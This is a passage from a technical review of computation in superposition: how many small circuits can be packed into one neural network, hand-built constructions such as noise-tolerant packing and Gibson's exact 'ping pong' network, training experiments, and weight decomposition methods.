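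The direct leak explains the failures at the first rotation. Suppose two active circuits share a neuron in each pool. Each circuit then reads one copy of its first coordinate that is too high by 2 plus the other circuit's rotated coordinate, and the same happens with its second coordinate. Averaging over six copies divides this error by six. The resulting error can be as large as 0.64 with one active neighbour and 1.28 with two (own derivation). Some circuits can therefore fail at the first rotation when three are active, but none can when only two are, which matches the measurements.

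The results for every circuit are somewhat optimistic. In the tests with one active circuit, each circuit rotated only one randomly chosen vector. The random samples covered at most 36 per cent of the possible pairs and about 0.2 per cent of the possible triples (own arithmetic). Linsefors and Bushnaq report that the largest errors still fluctuated a little as they added samples, and other triples may well produce larger errors.

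### Why the errors grew faster than predicted

According to the theory, squared errors should grow in proportion to depth, but they grew faster in the test. The difference became very visible from layer 3 on when the network held many circuits. Most of the theory's predictions were good while errors were small. Linsefors and Bushnaq attribute the difference to noise switching on neurons that should have stayed off, which let more noise through. They call this cascade a seizure, a name suggested by a commenter.

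The On-indicators of inactive circuits fail first. The step applied to them removes errors up to 0.25. If an inactive circuit shares a neuron with one active circuit, its On-indicator reads 1/6, or 0.17, which the step removes. If it shares different copies with two active circuits, its On-indicator reads 1/3, which is too large for the step to remove. This happens to about eight inactive circuits when two circuits are active, and to about 23 when three are (own arithmetic).

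If this circuit were the only one in the network, the step would reduce a false reading of 1/3 to 1/6 in the next layer and to zero in the layer after that. But each of the circuit's open neurons also serves a dozen other circuits, which pick up part of the false signal.

The breakdown cannot start this way when only one circuit is active, because no inactive circuit then has two active neighbours. The likely cause is that the ReLU acts on each large neuron separately, before a circuit averages its six copies. A neuron adds up the noise from all the disturbed circuits that use it. If there are three, they add 1 to its input and the negative weights subtract about 0.4, leaving 0.6, which is enough to activate the first neuron of the step. Assuming random connections, this already happens at layer 2 in about a fifth of the On-indicator positions that should be off (own derivation).

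More generally, the noise on a single closed neuron of this kind is typically about 2√(zST) · d/D. In the test, this is 0.46 with one active circuit and 0.80 with three, against a threshold of 0.5. The post's formula describes the average over all six copies, where much of the noise cancels, so it doesn't show how close individual neurons are to opening (own derivation).

The vector neurons are better protected because they stay off until their input exceeds the bias of 1, which is twice the threshold of the first On-indicator neuron. The On-indicator neurons also receive no input from the vector neurons, so false On-indicators can only come from other On-indicators (own derivation). This is consistent with how Linsefors and Bushnaq think the failures spread, from the On-indicators of inactive circuits to everything else.

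The On-indicators of active circuits stay accurate longer. Noise shifts both neurons of an active step by the same amount, so subtracting the second from the first cancels the shift. The theory therefore predicts no error, and in the early layers there was none. In later layers, with more active circuits or a more crowded network, the noise became large enough to switch off neurons that should have been on, and these On-indicators failed as well.

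### How much the packing gains

If each circuit had its own four neurons, the network would hold 250 circuits. The packing holds 557, or 2.2 times as many, but only for a few layers and a few active circuits.

The baseline of 250 circuits also favours the packing. Each circuit needs its On-indicator mainly to suppress noise from other circuits, which would be absent if each circuit had its own neurons. Two neurons with suitable biases can rotate a vector and return zero for an input of zero. The same 1,000 neurons could therefore run 500 rotations without error, even with all of them active at once (own derivation). Against a baseline of 500, the packing gains about 11 per cent. The baseline of 250 is right if the On-indicator stands for logic that each circuit would need anyway, as Linsefors and Bushnaq intend.

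With 557 circuits, T(d/D)² is 0.0089, more than twice the 0.004 limit that one of the post's authors gives for the construction to work. At this width, that limit allows no gain over dedicated neurons. The author concedes that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

If the same limit held for wider networks, a tenfold gain would require a D/d of about 2,500, as in the example network with 10,000 neurons per layer (own arithmetic). The test does not include networks that large.

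The limit may also become stricter as networks grow. A wider network has more closed neurons, so more of them will receive enough noise to open by chance. The full condition in the post is that T log(T) · d²/D² must be small. If this quantity can be no larger than it is for 250 circuits in the test network, a tenfold gain would require D/d to be about 4,900, nearly twice as much (own arithmetic).

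Linsefors and Bushnaq say it is already hard to fit in about twice as many circuits as a network could hold if each had its own neurons. They think more error correction could keep such a network stable for many more layers, but that fitting in many more independent circuits would be very difficult.

### Possible remedies

In the comments, Alex Gibson pointed out that the estimated capacity of about D²/d² circuits assumes that inactive circuits never switch on, but in the test they did. He asked how many circuits would fit if the design had to prevent this. The reply was that false activations occur only when errors grow large enough, and that sufficiently large values of T, D and S should prevent them.

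Increasing S, the number of copies of each circuit neuron, reduces the largest possible leak into an inactive circuit, which is z/S, but it increases the noise on each closed neuron in proportion to √S, because each neuron then serves more circuits. The network also cannot fit enough copies to keep an inactive circuit with three active neighbours below the threshold of 0.25. That would require at least 12 copies of each circuit neuron, but with 557 circuits in pools of 250 neurons, the pair count allows at most 11 (own derivation). A larger D reduces the noise without increasing the leak, provided T does not grow too quickly with D.

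Gibson also proposed giving each circuit more neurons for its On-indicator and applying the step to their average. The author replied that each On-indicator is already spread over six pairs of neurons and that the extra neurons would not make the noise more independent, but agreed that it might be better to devote more of the network to On-indicators and less to the vectors. However, this would make the circuits wider. Two more neurons per circuit would raise d from 4 to 6 and reduce D²/d² by more than half (own arithmetic).

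Gibson also suggested recording which circuits are active at the start, before noise accumulates, and preserving that record through the layers. His version used one extra neuron per circuit, but the author objected that a network in superposition has no such neurons to spare. With 557 more neurons per layer, the test network could hold 389 circuits on dedicated neurons, so the gain would fall from 2.2 to 1.4 (own arithmetic).

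Another option is to store the On-indicators in superposition and copy them from layer to layer instead of recomputing them. According to the author, this would prevent the On-indicators from failing as they did. It works only if the input determines which circuits will run, as it does in the test. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not use it because they wanted a method that would also work when later circuits depend on earlier results. Gibson replied that a record of the circuits active in the first layer would still help if some of them later turned off, because it would keep the others from switching on by mistake. However, it would also keep off any circuit that should start in a later layer.

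Separate error-correction layers, like those in the AND construction, could correct the On-indicators but not the rotated vectors, which can point in any direction. To correct the vectors too, the designer would have to restrict the circuits to a fixed set of angles.

Linsefors and Bushnaq also tried to implement the rotations more efficiently, without requiring the method to work for other circuits. The average error was smaller by a constant factor, but the results otherwise looked similar. *Block structured computation in superposition* gives a different construction that has no error when only one circuit is active at a time.

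## Packing without error when one circuit runs at a time

If only one circuit runs at a time, a packing can remove interference completely instead of keeping it small. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a network that can run any one of D²/d² circuits and outputs exactly what that circuit would output alone. The count D²/d² hides no constants or logarithms, although the network needs somewhat more than D neurons per layer.

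### Bouncing a signal between two blocks

Gibson divides the D neurons of each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons, so that one block can hold all the values of one circuit. Each circuit corresponds to a pair of blocks (i, j). Three blocks give nine pairs, and the 2,500 blocks of the example network give 6.25 million.

The network receives the circuit's d input values, x, together with labels for i and j. In the simplest version, each label is a one-hot code, a list of D/d numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the block. The first layer loads x into block i. The next layer moves the signal from block i to block j, and a single matrix multiplication does three things at once:

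1. The weights from block i to block j multiply the signal. They form a d × d matrix W₁(i,j), which the designer sets to the circuit's first-layer weights.
2. The label for i adds the circuit's bias, b₁(i,j), to block j.
3. The label for j adds a very large negative number to every block except j, so the ReLU sets all the others to zero.

Block j now holds ReLU(W₁(i,j)x + b₁(i,j)), the output of the circuit's first layer, and every other block is silent. The following layer sends the signal back in the same way, which leaves block i with

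ReLU(W₂(j,i) ReLU(W₁(i,j)x + b₁(i,j)) + b₂(j,i)).

Each crossing applies one layer of the circuit. After L crossings, a final layer moves the result to a fixed output position.

The large negative bias makes the result exact. Block i connects to every block, so the signal also passes through the weights of the 2,499 other circuits whose pair begins with i. Their outputs reach their own second blocks at full strength, but the bias pushes them below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Noise-tolerant packing also uses the flat part of the ReLU, but it can only remove leaks below a fairly low threshold. Here, if the inputs are bounded, the designer can make the bias larger than any output a circuit could produce (own derivation).

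The pairs also give each circuit its own d² weights between any two layers, because two circuits can share their first block or their second, but not both. In the example, 2,500 circuits use each neuron in a block, but only one uses each weight between blocks (own arithmetic).

### Width, depth and the parameter count

Two one-hot labels would add 2D/d neurons to each layer. Gibson avoids nearly half of these by writing one label in binary, which takes 12 digits for 2,500 blocks.

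A binary label is enough to silence every block except the chosen one. For each block, the layer can count the digits in which the label differs from the block's number and subtract a large multiple of that count. Only the chosen block has a count of zero. The count is a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant, so ordinary weights and biases can compute it (own derivation). But the label that supplies the circuit's bias has to stay one-hot, because the 2,500 circuits that enter a given block may need unrelated biases, and weighted sums of 12 digits cannot produce them all.

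The bias depends on the block the signal leaves, and the silencing depends on the block it enters, so the two labels swap formats each time the signal passes from one block to the next.

| Crossing | Signal moves | Weights | One-hot label | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from i to j | W₁(i,j) | i | j |
| 2 | from j to i | W₂(j,i) | j | i |
| 3 | from i to j | W₃(i,j) | i | j |

The network therefore has L + 2 layers, each with D + D/d + ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉ neurons, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, this gives 12,512 neurons per layer. If the labels have to fit within the original 10,000 neurons, there is room for 1,997 blocks and about 4 million circuits, compared with 2,500 circuits on dedicated neurons. The network of 1,000 neurons that held 557 rotation circuits could hold 39,204 circuits of the same width this way (own arithmetic).

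Gibson compares the result with a simple parameter count. Dividing the large network's weights and biases by those of one circuit gives, for large D, a limit of

(D²/d²) · (1 + 1/d) · (L + 2)/L

circuits. The construction falls short of this only by the last two factors, which come from the one-hot label and the two extra layers. Five-layer circuits of four neurons reach about 57 per cent of the limit, and hundred-layer circuits of 64 neurons would reach about 97 per cent (own arithmetic). The count assumes that every change to a network's parameters changes its behaviour, which is not quite true of ReLU networks.

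The two extra layers are wasteful because the input always arrives at the same d neurons. In the example, every pass uses the same 63,000 or so of the first layer's 157 million parameters (own arithmetic), so the rest of that layer can hold almost nothing about individual circuits. The last layer has the same problem with the output. Gibson suspects that the problem goes beyond this particular construction and would welcome even an impractical way around it.

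Gibson tested an earlier version, with two one-hot labels, on 16,384 random circuits of eight neurons each in a network of width 1,280. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 160 would fit (own arithmetic). The circuits had only one layer, but he argues that this is enough because the output has the same format as the input. That is reasonable for an exact method, which has no error to build up over further layers.

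### The case for exact designs

Gibson is sceptical of any scheme that lets noise into the intermediate layers, because a small error in an early layer may become a large one at the output. A neural network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, can be enormous. Gibson wants actual numbers because formulas that describe only how capacity grows with width omit the constant factors that would reflect this effect.

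Magnified errors can greatly reduce capacity, which falls with the square of the required precision in the noise-tolerant constructions. If later layers magnified errors a thousandfold, capacity would shrink by a factor of a million, from the example's 6.25 million circuits to about six (own arithmetic). However, the Lipschitz constant describes the worst possible disturbance, and ordinary interference may be much less harmful. The plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 suggest that at least some small disturbances fade.

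Gibson instead looks for designs that work perfectly with high probability and fail completely otherwise. *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* gives an example in which a network has to assign equal probability to a few tokens (words or parts of words) that are active at once, out of a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The designer gives every token a random set of neurons, and each active token switches on all the neurons in its set. A ReLU layer then evens out the values, so that a neuron in several active sets counts no more than a neuron in one. A token gets the highest score only if its whole set is on.

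An active token always passes this test. An inactive one passes only if the active tokens cover its entire set, in which case the network treats it as active. If half the neurons are on and each set has 20 neurons, this happens to a given inactive token about once in a million inputs (own arithmetic). The design identifies which items are active, but it does not run a different computation for each.

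It is less clear that trained networks would use anything like the ping pong method. *Challenge* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, July 2026) describes a similar method for storing facts, where a fact is a pair of tokens with an arbitrary label. The network has one neuron for each possible first token. Large negative weights from the first token turn off all of these neurons except its own, and the second token sets the remaining neuron to the number of the correct label. An extra neuron that is always on lets the output layer convert that number into the right answer. With 1,000 tokens, 1,001 neurons can store all million pairs without error (own arithmetic). Only two neurons are active for each fact, and Linsefors and Bushnaq consider the method very unlike what trained models learn. The ping pong network is almost as sparse, with at most four of the example's 10,000 block neurons active in addition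 to the labels.

### More than one active circuit

Gibson acknowledges that the construction does not extend directly to larger z, though he expects the strategy to remain useful. Suppose circuits (1, 2) and (3, 4) are both active, and the network keeps blocks 2 and 4 open. Block 2 then receives the signal from block 1 through the correct weights, but it also receives the signal from block 3 through the weights of circuit (3, 2), which should be inactive. This unwanted signal arrives at full strength, whereas in the noise-tolerant packing it would arrive at 1/S of full strength or not at all. The negative bias cannot remove it because block 2 has to stay open (own derivation).

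One way to keep the circuits apart is to build z copies of the whole network side by side and run one circuit in each. In a fixed total width, each copy has only 1/z of the neurons, so the capacity falls to about D²/(z²d²), the same scaling as the worst-case limit for noise-tolerant packing. The circuits can also run one after another in a network about z times as deep. Both methods need a way to assign each active circuit to a free copy or a turn. That assignment depends on which other circuits are active, so a fixed linear map that handles each circuit's input separately cannot make it (own derivation).

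### Hiding the circuit in its input

In the discussion beneath the post, one participant raised a problem with how these puzzles define success. The designer may choose each circuit's linear map from its input into the large network. If the circuit's input values always add up to more than some positive minimum, that map can multiply their sum by any pattern of zeros and ones. Two ReLUs, combined into a function that is flat on both sides, can then turn every positive entry into exactly 1. The input map can therefore send any binary message that depends only on which circuit is active.

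The message could simply list the circuit's weights. The large network would then need only a general emulator, a fixed set of layers that reads the list and carries out the computation it describes. ReLUs can do the necessary multiplication. For a value x between 0 and some maximum M, and a binary digit b,

ReLU(x + Mb − M)

is x when b is 1 and zero when b is 0. Adding several such terms, scaled by powers of two, multiplies x by any binary number. A circuit with five layers of 16 weights, at 8 bits each, needs a message of only 640 digits (own derivation and arithmetic). The same emulator would serve every circuit, so the number of circuits would no longer depend on the size of the network.

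This trick does not overcome the parameter-counting limit, because it still stores the weights in the input map, which the count leaves out. The participant who proposed it called it "pretty silly" because a real network would have to store those bits somewhere. But under the current rules, the emulator would outperform every packing that keeps the weights in the network itself. Another participant agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up.

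The proposed repair is to fix the input format so that the network receives only the circuit's input values and a binary code of about log₂ T digits, which is just enough to identify one of T circuits but not to describe its weights. For 6.25 million circuits, the code has 23 digits. The ping pong construction needs almost no change to work with this format. It can start from two binary labels of 12 digits each, and the loading layer can convert the first label to one-hot form while it places x in block i (own derivation). The large network does contain the weights of all the circuits, so the construction's capacity does not come from information hidden in the input.

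As another safeguard, the participant who agreed with the objection suggested considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the width of the network, so that a full description of a circuit would not fit into one layer. At one digit per neuron, the circuits in the example would need more than 78 layers for their descriptions to exceed 10,000 neurons (own arithmetic). The participant called this fix "hacky".

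### Whole models stored behind keys

The labels in the ping pong network act as a key that selects one set of weights. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, had already used keys to store whole networks on top of one another, with noise instead of exact retrieval. Each stored model has the same shape as the network that holds it. In every layer, model k has a weight matrix Wₖ and a key Cₖ, an invertible matrix that Cheung and colleagues call its context. The network stores the sum

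W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + W₃C₃⁻¹ + …

Multiplying by the key of model k retrieves

WCₖ = Wₖ + Σ WᵢCᵢ⁻¹Cₖ,

where the sum covers all the other models. If the keys are random rotations, the matrices in this sum have no systematic relation to the input, and their effects largely cancel.

A full rotation has as many entries as a square layer has weights, so storing one for each model would save nothing. A random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input neuron, takes much less storage and is the easiest key to implement. The network flips the signs of the inputs marked −1 before multiplying by W. This undoes the flips made when the chosen model's weights were stored. The other models' contributions get random signs and average to zero.

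In a layer with D inputs, each additional stored model adds noise roughly 1/√D the size of the correct signal, as long as the signal's terms do not mostly cancel. With T models stored, the total noise is about √((T − 1)/D) times the signal. For 50 models, that is 0.62 times the signal with 128 inputs and 0.15 times with 2,048 (own arithmetic).

Cheung and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. They trained a network with two hidden layers on the tasks one after another, for 1,000 steps each, with a new key for each task. Training on a new task normally ruins a network's performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With keys, updates for one task affect the others mostly as random noise.

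After training on all 50 tasks, average accuracy on the last ten was 97.6 per cent with keys made of signs and 61.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Two earlier methods for reducing forgetting reached 97.0 and 97.2 per cent, but Cheung and colleagues took those figures from another paper, so the small differences are weak evidence. The average leaves out the 40 oldest tasks. Accuracy on the first task is a harder test, and it hardly changed during training on the other 49 when the network had 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. Narrower networks forgot more, which is consistent with the noise estimate.

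Fifty unrelated models with D² weights each cannot all be stored accurately in one matrix of D² weights. The method relies on the models having far more weights than their tasks need, and on a classifier's ability to give the right answer despite a noisy signal. In another experiment, with slowly rotating images, Cheung and colleagues stored 1,000 models instead of 10, and accuracy fell, perhaps partly because each model had less training data.

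They left open how many models a network can hold and how it could select the key without being given the task. The later work on circuits addresses the first question for networks much smaller than their host. The noise-tolerant packings need no separate key, because a circuit runs when its own input is non-zero. Gibson's exact version still needs a label with every input.

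## Whether training finds packed circuits

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but real networks get their weights from gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. No theorem guarantees that it finds weights that pack many circuits into one network. The evidence so far comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Most have a single layer of shared neurons, and none holds independent circuits several layers deep.

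### One hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

Dan Braun and colleagues trained one such network in 2025 as a test case for methods that split a model's weights into parts. The network receives 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between −1 and 1, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A residual connection carries x to the output, so the network's 50 neurons only need to compute ReLU(x).

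A naive solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input adds an average squared error of 1/6 whenever it is present, so the average loss per feature is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss and treated all 100 inputs alike. It therefore seemed to compute twice as many ReLUs as it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network writes its inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space along random directions and reads them back along the same directions. The directions overlap slightly, so every output also receives a little of the other inputs. The neurons have to correct for this, so their actual target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

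Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and varied M. Without mixing, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. With a random M, it again beat the naive solution, and its advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the loss immediately rose to the naive level. This is evidence against Braun and colleagues' suspicion that the residual connection only made training easier.

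The extra term makes the task easier, and the reason is clearest when only one input is present. The outputs of 50 neurons can cover at most 50 independent directions, while the correct outputs for 100 inputs need 100. Without mixing, every missed direction adds the same amount to the loss, and no network of this kind can get below 0.0833. Mixing stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can cover the stretched ones and miss the shrunken ones, which add less to the loss. If the neurons respond only to positive inputs and M is symmetric, the theoretical lower bound on the loss is smallest at a standard deviation of about 0.028, close to the measured optimum (own derivation).

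The trained weights fit this account because they lie mostly in the 50 directions that the mixing favours. But Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the network. Weights they built from M alone also beat 0.0833, though by less than the trained weights did. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

### Sparse codes from a fourth-power loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition*. Trained on squared error, their 50-neuron network still learned half of the 100 features and none of the rest.

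When the network was then trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 features about equally well. The same happened with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and the results hardly varied across ten random starting points. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times the trained network's.

The learned weights into the neurons form two groups, around 0.34 and −0.02, which clearly separates each feature's five to seven neurons from the rest. To check that these sets of neurons identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output switched to the second feature.

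The choice of neurons hardly matters, provided the sets overlap little. With random sets of five neurons and only three fitted numbers in place of the learned weights, the loss was 1.9 times that of the trained network. Sets that were spread evenly over the neurons and overlapped as little as possible lowered this to 1.12 times. The corrected construction also limits overlap, by letting two circuit neurons share at most one large neuron. The trained network is close to the limit of that rule, because its 100 sets use roughly 1,225 pairs of neurons and 50 neurons form exactly 1,225 pairs (own arithmetic).

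### Why squared error tolerates collisions

Suppose one of the 100 features is present with value 1. If every feature has one randomly chosen neuron, the present feature shares its neuron with about two others, and their outputs are wrongly 1. If every feature has five neurons and no two features share more than one, about 50 other outputs are wrongly 0.2. The squared errors add up to 2 in both cases, but the fourth powers of the errors add up to 2 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

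The table gives the total error for each present feature after the network scales down its outputs by the best amount to reduce these leaks (own derivation).

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features with a neuron each, 50 ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| every feature on one random neuron | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| every feature on five neurons | 0.67 | 0.03 |

With squared error, ignoring half the features is best, and if features share neurons, it makes no difference whether they collide completely or overlap slightly. With fourth-power error, spreading each feature over several neurons is far better. For S neurons per feature and an error exponent of q, the leak is proportional to S^(2−q). Spreading therefore brings no benefit at q = 2 and starts to help above it (own derivation), which fits the finding that every larger exponent produced shared codes.

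A commenter beneath the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* made a similar calculation for features that a network only stores. Let T be the number of features, D the number of neurons and p the chance that a feature is present. The squared error per feature is then Tp/(T + D) for random directions and p(1 − p)(T − D)/T if D features get a neuron each. By these formulas, dedicated neurons have the lower squared error at every p. The commenter rightly notes that squared error is equally low when some features have identical directions, but makes an algebra slip and concludes that sharing neurons is better below p = 0.2 for 100 features and 50 neurons.

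Linsefors has made the same point about circuits. A network trained on squared error may put two circuits on exactly the same neurons. She does not count this as computation in superposition, because nothing separates the circuits.

The choice of loss also affects what counts as success. With one feature present, the 50-direction limit still applies to the network trained on the fourth power, so its total squared error cannot be below the naive solution's 0.5. The network's output for that feature is about 0.81 of the correct value, which accounts for only 0.04 of the error. The remaining 0.46 or more must come from small errors in the other 99 outputs (own derivation). The network computes 100 functions if small errors on all of them are acceptable. In a deeper network, they would be acceptable only if later layers could remove them.

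### A dense solution for pairwise ANDs

Training can also produce the opposite of a sparse code. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three present at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, and a linear output layer read the ANDs from those neurons. The loss was the root of the mean squared error, weighted so that the group of pairs with neither input present, the group with one and the group with both contributed equally. Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights.

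In the trained network, every neuron applies one of two weights to each input, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, apparently assigned at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, they produce the following activations.

| Inputs present | A: 0.1 and 0.1 | B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
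|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Every neuron contributes to every output. Other inputs that are present add noise to each neuron, but the output layer averages over hundreds of neurons, which removes much of that noise.

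This is evidence against the idea that training always favours sparse connections. The network stayed dense even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own, so a shortage of neurons did not cause the density. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is on the order of s²/D in the dense network and s/(√D log² m) in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, where s is the number of inputs present, D the number of neurons and m the total number of inputs. Newgas describes these estimates as approximations without rigorous proof. By these estimates, dense connections give a smaller error in wide networks with few inputs present. Weight decay also favours dense connections, because ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of a single weight of 1 (own arithmetic).

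The experiment is a weaker test of sparse packing than it appears. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron reads a fraction log² m/√D of the inputs, where m is the number of inputs and D the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons this is about 67 per cent (own arithmetic with natural logarithms), so even this sparse construction would be dense at that size. The first layer also had little to learn. When Newgas froze it at random weights, the output layer learned to read the ANDs in a similar way, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

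Most importantly, the network has only one computing layer, so it never has to suppress the noise in its results. By Newgas's formula, a typical reading at the standard settings would be off by about 0.18. That error is tolerable for one AND, but the errors on all 4,950 readings, taken as a vector, would be about seven times as long as the signal from the three true ANDs (own arithmetic, assuming the ReLU passes a third of the noise variance).

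### Other trained networks

In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, Gibson trained a one-layer network to assign equal probability to a few active tokens. His hand-built design for this task is a hypothesis about the trained network. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and heavily penalises giving a correct token almost no probability. The trained network also learned a sparse, seemingly random set of neurons for each token, and its output layer reads the token from exactly the same set.

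The trained network typically made the same kind of mistake as the hand-built design, which was to include extra tokens whose sets the correct tokens happened to cover. Gibson's explanation of the weights is incomplete, because it predicts less even probabilities than the network produces. He trained the network with AdamW, an optimiser that normally includes weight decay, so weight decay alone probably does not prevent sparse codes.

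In two other cases, trained networks partly match designs made by hand. In 2025, Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the learned weights reveal groups of neurons that serve particular outputs, as in Adler and Shavit's construction. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* compares a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names with a trained one. The trained network only partly uses the same mechanism.

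### Noise at the inputs

In a deep packing, every layer after the first receives noisy inputs. Linsefors simulated this by adding noise to the inputs of a network with one computing layer. After training with this noise, the circuits connected sparsely to the neurons, which they had not done when she first trained the network on clean inputs. She takes this as a sign that an MLP has no entirely different way to filter such noise, which would support the theoretical argument for sparse neuron use.

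Linsefors calls the evidence very preliminary and the work unfinished, and she gives no network sizes or measurements. She also trained the networks on squared error, which she now thinks was probably the wrong loss. She still counts the results as weak evidence, arguing that the need to stop noise from growing does not depend on the loss.

The network trained on the fourth power learned sparse connections from clean inputs, so noise is not their only possible cause. Random noise is also only a rough substitute for a real earlier layer. In a packing, the noise comes from particular circuits through fixed weights, so a trained network could learn to cancel some of it, which it cannot do when the noise is redrawn at random for every input (own argument).

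### What a decisive experiment needs

A decisive experiment would train a network with at least two layers of shared neurons after the input, because the largest error in a packing first appears in layer 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether their sparse codes persist in deeper networks with several bottlenecks, and whether anything like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear.

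The network would have to learn many independent circuits, such as small MLPs with random weights. If the circuits resembled one another, the network could learn what they share and seem to hold more of them than it does. Researchers would also need to check the target for unintended terms that make the task easier, as the residual connection in Braun's network shows.

There must also be clearly more circuits than dedicated neurons could run. The rule of thumb from the hand-built test, that T(d/D)² should stay below 0.004, allows twice that number only when D/d is at least 500. For circuits of four neurons, that means about 1,000 circuits in a network with 2,000 neurons per layer (own arithmetic). Training might find a better packing than the hand-built one, but failing to find one in a much narrower network would be weak evidence that training can't pack circuits.

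Experimenters should control how many circuits are active and test each network at activity levels other than the one used in training. Braun and colleagues tested their networks only at the training level. Bhagat and colleagues later found two kinds of solution, one for sparse inputs and one for dense inputs, and testing only at the training level does not distinguish them.

The loss should penalise a few large errors more than many small ones. The discussion beneath the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* includes two suggested alternatives, which are to make the correct answers more discrete or to use a task whose later steps depend on many roughly computed intermediate results. Independent circuits several layers deep would already have some of that dependence.

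Any claim of success also needs a stated standard of error. *The Ball and the Box* calculates the width at which one layer with random feature directions can compute the AND of every pair of m features when s of them are present. If s is small enough compared with m, the layer needs a width of about 4s log m for the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero. For every output to be right with high probability, about 2s log m is enough. The first standard is stricter because a few rare inputs produce many errors at once and raise the average. Both figures assume the best thresholds. With thresholds halfway between the correct values, the widths are four times as large.

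Finally, researchers cannot tell from good outputs alone how the network produces them. The AND of every pair can be read from even a random layer, so Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that later layers use a computed value. To test a trained packing, an experimenter could change the activations on one circuit's neurons in an early layer. That circuit's output should change by the amount calculated from its own weights, while the outputs of the other active circuits stay nearly the same.

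## Real models as collections of sparsely used mechanisms

In the corrected construction, every weight matrix of the large network is a sum with one term for each circuit, and only a few of those terms matter on any input. The weights of a trained language model may similarly be a sum of many mechanisms, most of them inactive on any given token.

If a real model is a collection of sparsely used mechanisms, the constructions imply that its weights must specify every mechanism, so its parameter count limits how many it can hold. They also imply that if many mechanisms share neurons across several layers, each should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because noise spreads through active neurons.

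The constructions assume that the small networks are independent and sparsely active, but a trained model's mechanisms need not be either. Its mechanisms could feed into one another or do similar things. Its weights might still be a sum of sparsely used parts, but the capacity formulas would no longer apply directly.

### Splitting weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition tests the picture by starting from trained weights and trying to recover the terms of the sum. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices of the form uvᵀ. Each one measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. These parts must add up to the original matrix, but there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms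 in superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method looks for a split in which the model needs few parts on each input. Separate networks, trained alongside the parts, estimate each part's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A fully needed part always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength between 0 and 1. The model's output should stay about the same for every combination of values of r. A penalty on g pushes as many parts as possible towards 0.

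Removing all the unneeded parts together is only one of these combinations. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed.

The strict rule also prevents cheating with a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate part for each text in the training data that reproduces the model's output on that text. Using only the right part would give perfect results, but the parts would have no connection to how the model works. Under the strict rule, the other parts may stay on in any combination, which would make the output wrong.

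The 2025 method draws the values of r at random in each training step because there are far too many combinations to check every one. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to recover the known mechanisms of toy models.

### From random to adversarial removal

Random draws mostly test the average case. When thousands of parts are unneeded, the effects of weakening a random selection can largely cancel, even if weakening some other selection would ruin the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they moved to language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In decompositions trained only with random removal, they found removals that made the output match the original model worse than chance. So they added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, and trained the parts to withstand it.

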